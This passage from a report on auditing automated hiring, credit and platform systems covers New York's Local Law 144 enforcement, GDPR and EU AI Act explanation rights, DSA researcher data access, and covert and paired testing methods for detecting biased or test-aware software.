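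The published audits give an incomplete picture of bias. Only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected fell below the four-fifths mark. But auditors interviewed for a companion study thought that many tools on the market fall below it, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) gathered every audit they could find up to November 2024, and ended up with 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for only about 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies. The city kept no central collection, some employers replaced old audits with new ones, and one report disappeared before the researchers had saved a proper copy.

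Gerchick and colleagues also object to how the audits measure bias. For software that scores candidates, the law compares the share of each group that scores above the median, even if the employer interviews only the top few. Suppose two groups have normally distributed scores with the same average, but the standard deviation is 10 points in one and 8 in the other. Half of each group scores above the median, so the audit shows no difference between them. But a pass mark that admits 5 per cent of the first group admits only 2 per cent of the second. A field test that records who gets an interview would measure the gap at the pass mark the employer uses.

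### Enforcement in New York

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In June 2025 its commissioner at the time told the city council that the department was not an expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination, had received no new resources to enforce the law, and had not received a significant number of complaints (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025).

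The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, gave one reason for this in December 2025. In a kind of covert test, the Comptroller's staff had called the city's 311 helpline posing as people with complaints about hiring software. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75 per cent of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* adds that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. The department had received two complaints about such tools in two years, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog* (2026).

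The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. All 32 came from Cornell and American Civil Liberties Union lists of employers that had published an audit. The department therefore could not have found an employer that used software without publishing an audit, however carefully it read the published ones.

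The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed, for example, to interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools. But Timko and Schmidt report that it declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. Wright and colleagues thought the law gave the department no power to do this. The Comptroller concluded that the department had the power but rarely used it.

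The department has changed since then. Its new commissioner is Sam Levine, who wrote to Facebook in 2021 as a federal official after the company shut out New York University's researchers. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a bigger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division, with algorithmic decisions among its early priorities. In an autumn speech, Levine emphasised enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). A bill introduced in May would give the department an AI office with its own complaints portal. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* requires a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees. Neither measure stops employers from deciding whether their own software is covered, and better handling of complaints helps little if applicants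 do not know that software rejected them.

### The right to ask in Europe

Article 22 of the EU's GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. This right does not apply if a contract requires such a decision, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the organisation usually has to let the person contest the decision and have a human review it. Article 15 lets anyone ask an organisation for the data it holds on them. If the organisation makes automated decisions of this kind, it must say so and give "meaningful information about the logic involved".

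The word "solely" creates much the same gap as New York's definition, because an organisation can say that a person made the final decision. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the gap in *SCHUFA* (2023). A lender had turned down an applicant in Germany after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a credit agency. The agency told her the score and roughly how such scores work, but refused to say which data it had used or how it had weighted them. It argued that it only produced scores and lenders made the decisions. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would get no explanation from anyone, since the lender usually does not know how the agency calculated the score.

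That test depends on what happens in practice. The German court had found that lenders refused consumer loans to applicants with poor scores in almost every case. The same reasoning could apply to a vendor's score for job applicants. But when a vendor processes applications on the employer's behalf, as many do, the applicant has to send the request to the employer.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation, in terms she could understand, of which of her data the company's credit agency had used and how. A complex formula would not be enough. The Court suggested that the agency might explain the result by telling her how far different data would have changed it. If the agency claims that the formula is a trade secret, it must show the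 disputed information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much she may see.

An auditor can check this kind of explanation because it makes the same comparison as a paired test. If a company says an applicant would have been approved with £5,000 more income, the auditor can send an otherwise identical application with that higher income.

### Checking an inference with an access request

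Suppose a volunteer applies for a job under her own name and is rejected four minutes later, and the auditor suspects that software made the decision. The volunteer can ask the employer for any score, ranking or comments attached to her application, and ask whether an automated process rejected her. The employer normally has a month to reply, or up to three months if the request is complex.

She can also ask when anyone opened her file. In *Pankki S* (2023), a case about a Finnish bank, the Court of Justice held that people can find out when and for what purpose an organisation's staff consulted their data, though not usually which members of staff. If the employer says that a recruiter assessed the application but its log shows that nobody opened it before the rejection, the auditor has far better evidence than the four-minute delay. If the log shows that someone opened the application for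 only two seconds, that would raise the same doubts as the refusals that Cigna's doctors signed in batches. This request only helps if the employer keeps such a log.

Uber drivers have used these rights in court. Several argued that software had closed their accounts for alleged fraud, and Uber replied that its staff had reviewed the decisions. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found, on the evidence Uber had given, that the staff's role was little more than symbolic. An outside tester could not have established this, because the test would require getting drivers dismissed for fraud repeatedly.

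The auditor should finish testing an employer before any volunteer sends it an access request, since the request may reveal the audit. But many employers delete rejected applications after a few months, so waiting too long is also risky. The Court of Justice has held that people need not give a reason for asking. An organisation may still refuse requests that are "manifestly unfounded or excessive", and an employer that received fifty similar letters in a week would probably try that argument.

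An invented applicant cannot make an access request under the GDPR, which protects only information about living people. The researcher might claim that the applicant's email address is their own, but the score would still describe the invented applicant. An employer that reasonably doubts the requester's identity may also ask for proof, which the researcher would have to forge. An audit that plans to use access requests therefore needs real volunteers for at least some of its applications.

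### What the AI Act will add

The main notice duty in the EU's AI Act goes further than the GDPR by also covering software that only assists a person. The Act classes certain systems as high-risk, including those that filter job applications, assess people's creditworthiness, or set prices for life and health insurance. An organisation that uses such a system to make or help make decisions about people must tell them. Employers must also inform their workers before using one on them. Anyone significantly and adversely affected by a decision based on such a system can ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main reasons for the decision.

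The duties on organisations that use high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 EU legislators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for all of the uses just listed. They did not postpone the right to an explanation, which is in a different chapter of the Act. However, that right applies only to high-risk systems, and legislators postponed the rules that define those systems, so it is doubtful that anyone can rely on it before December 2027. One narrower duty, in force since August 2026, requires suppliers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious. It would cover a leasing agent like the one that turned away Elizabeth Richardson, if it operated in the EU.

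The Act will still leave gaps after 2027. It does not list ordinary rental screening, car insurance or retail prices as high-risk. Its definition of AI excludes programs that only follow rules written entirely by people, so a plain knock-out rule would need no notice under the Act, although the GDPR would still apply. A supplier can also decide that its system is not high-risk because it does not materially influence decisions, unless the system profiles people. Software that scores applicants on their characteristics would normally count as profiling, so suppliers have less room to exempt themselves than employers do in New York.

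### Researchers' access to platform data

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act lets researchers request the internal records of online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including Facebook, LinkedIn and Amazon. It does not cover employers, landlords or insurers.

The article provides two kinds of access. One is to data that is not public, which researchers have been able to request since 29 October 2025 by applying to a national regulator. For most of the big platforms, this is the Irish regulator. Researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can keep the data secure. Their project must also concern a "systemic risk" in the EU, and discrimination can qualify. The regulator has up to 80 working days to decide whether to send the platform a formal request. The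 platform can then ask the regulator to change the request if it does not have the data, or if handing it over would endanger security or trade secrets.

A researcher studying job advertisements could ask LinkedIn how many men and women saw each one. Imana and colleagues had to infer those numbers from voters' counties. Another researcher could ask X for the internal logs behind the moderation records in which it reported no delay. Researchers must specify the data they want without having seen the platform's systems, so the rules also require each platform to publish an overview of the data it holds.

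Four months is a long wait to study a system that may change every few weeks, but access to public data has had more serious problems. Article 40 also requires platforms to let qualifying researchers collect this data without full vetting. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook, Instagram and TikTok had made this so burdensome that researchers were often left with partial or unreliable data. On 5 December 2025 it fined X €120 million, its first fine under the act. One of the three grounds was that X had obstructed researchers, partly through terms that forbade them to scrape public posts. X has challenged the decision in court.

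Official access removes the risk of being sued over fake accounts, and the records cover real users, including years of history that a sock puppet lacks. But the platform chooses what to extract, and may get it wrong. In 2021 Facebook apologised to researchers after giving them data that left out about half of its American users. Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino found the error because the figures did not match a report Facebook had published. Without a separate source to check against, the researchers might not have noticed.

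### When the organisation knows

An organisation that knows about an audit can also change its behaviour while the audit lasts, as Volkswagen did in emissions testing. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University drove Volkswagen diesels on ordinary roads and measured emissions many times the legal limit, although the same models had passed the official laboratory tests. Volkswagen later admitted that its software recognised the tests and turned up the emission controls during them.

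In *The Tradeoffs of Transparency*, Agan, Cowgill and Gee (2023) measured the effect of disclosure by hiring recruiters to assess job candidates with randomly assigned genders. They told one group that it was screening for an employer and the other that it was taking part in an academic study. Recruiters who knew about the study were less keen on the male candidates, while their view of the female candidates did not detectably change, so the gap in favour of men shrank. *Rethinking Measurement*, a poster by Adebayo, a research assistant on the project, gives the pilot figures. Women were about six percentage points less likely than men to get a callback when recruiters did not know about the study, and about two points less likely when they did.

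An open audit would therefore have missed about two-thirds of the gap. The figures are preliminary, and some of the difference may arise because recruiters who agree to join a study are not typical of those who accept a paid job. Agan, Cowgill and Gee (2025) registered a larger experiment to examine this. They planned to invite about 16,000 freelance recruiters and hire 1,440, each of whom would assess 12 candidates for a construction firm. The experiment also varies race and criminal record. It uses other groups of recruiters to test possible reasons for the difference, for example by promising confidentiality or making clear that the job will not lead to more work. The researchers had planned to finish in June 2026, and the registration lists no results.

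With 360 recruiters in each of the two main groups, the study was calculated to have 98.6 per cent power to detect a change of ten points. If disclosure narrows the gap by only four points, as in the pilot, power falls to roughly 40 per cent at the same precision. A non-significant result for gender would then be weak evidence that recruiters behave the same way when observed.

A company can change its software's settings for the length of an audit or give the auditor a different version. If it can recognise the auditor's queries, it can answer those fairly and treat everyone else as before. Computer scientists have studied how much an auditor can learn from a company willing to do this. Their theoretical results show that when a model is flexible enough to produce any pattern of answers, no method of choosing queries estimates its bias better than picking them at random, because good answers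 to some queries put no limit on the answers to the rest.

Explanations have a similar weakness, known as the bouncer problem. A nightclub bouncer who turns a guest away because of race can blame the guest's shoes, and the guest cannot disprove this without help from someone else, such as a person who got in wearing the same shoes.

Covert tests add most to official access when they check whether the company treats the auditor and the public alike. The auditor can submit the same profiles twice, once through the official channel and once as an ordinary applicant, and compare the results. If the company treats the public differently in 5 per cent of cases, an auditor using 60 profiles has a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one mismatch (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). This works if the software always gives the same result for the same file. If its scores vary, as Talenteria's did, some mismatches will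 occur anyway, so the auditor first has to find out how often two copies of a file sent through the same channel get different results.

The comparison needs few covert applications because they only have to show whether the official data can be trusted. The official data, with many thousands of real cases, can then be used to measure bias. The official submission should come after the covert one so that the covert profiles are not recognised.

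### Disclosures as a source of ground truth

Auditors who infer automation from reply times or probes rarely learn whether they were right, but they could use disclosures to check. Suppose an auditor runs the same tests on 50 employers whose replies to access requests confirm that software rejects applicants, and on 50 whose logs show that a person read every application. The tests flag 30 of the first group and five of the second. They detect 60 per cent of the automated employers and wrongly flag 10 per cent of the others, which gives a likelihood ratio of 6.

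The auditor can then use the tests on employers that have disclosed nothing. If the tests flag 25 out of 100 employers, about 30 of the 100 automate, because the tests would flag 18 of those 30 (60 per cent) and 7 of the other 70 (10 per cent). So about 18 of the 25 flagged employers would be using software. Without the disclosures, the auditor would have had to guess both error rates, as in the earlier example of a rejection at 1:50 a.m.

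Fifty employers is a small sample for estimating the false-alarm rate. The test gave five false alarms, or 10 per cent, but the true rate could be 20 per cent. If it is, only about one in eight of the undisclosed employers would be automating, rather than nearly one in three.

How the auditor finds employers for the comparison also matters. Those that publish notices in New York have chosen to regard themselves as covered, and may have little to hide. An employer that wants to conceal its software can delay its rejection emails, so tests calibrated on the open employers would miss it more often than expected. Vendors that share records voluntarily, as pymetrics did, may be unusual in the same way. Access requests avoid some of this bias because employers in the EU have to answer them. If volunteers apply to employers chosen at random and then ask each one how it decided, some replies will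 come from employers that would never have disclosed their software unprompted, and the auditor can check doubtful replies against the logs.
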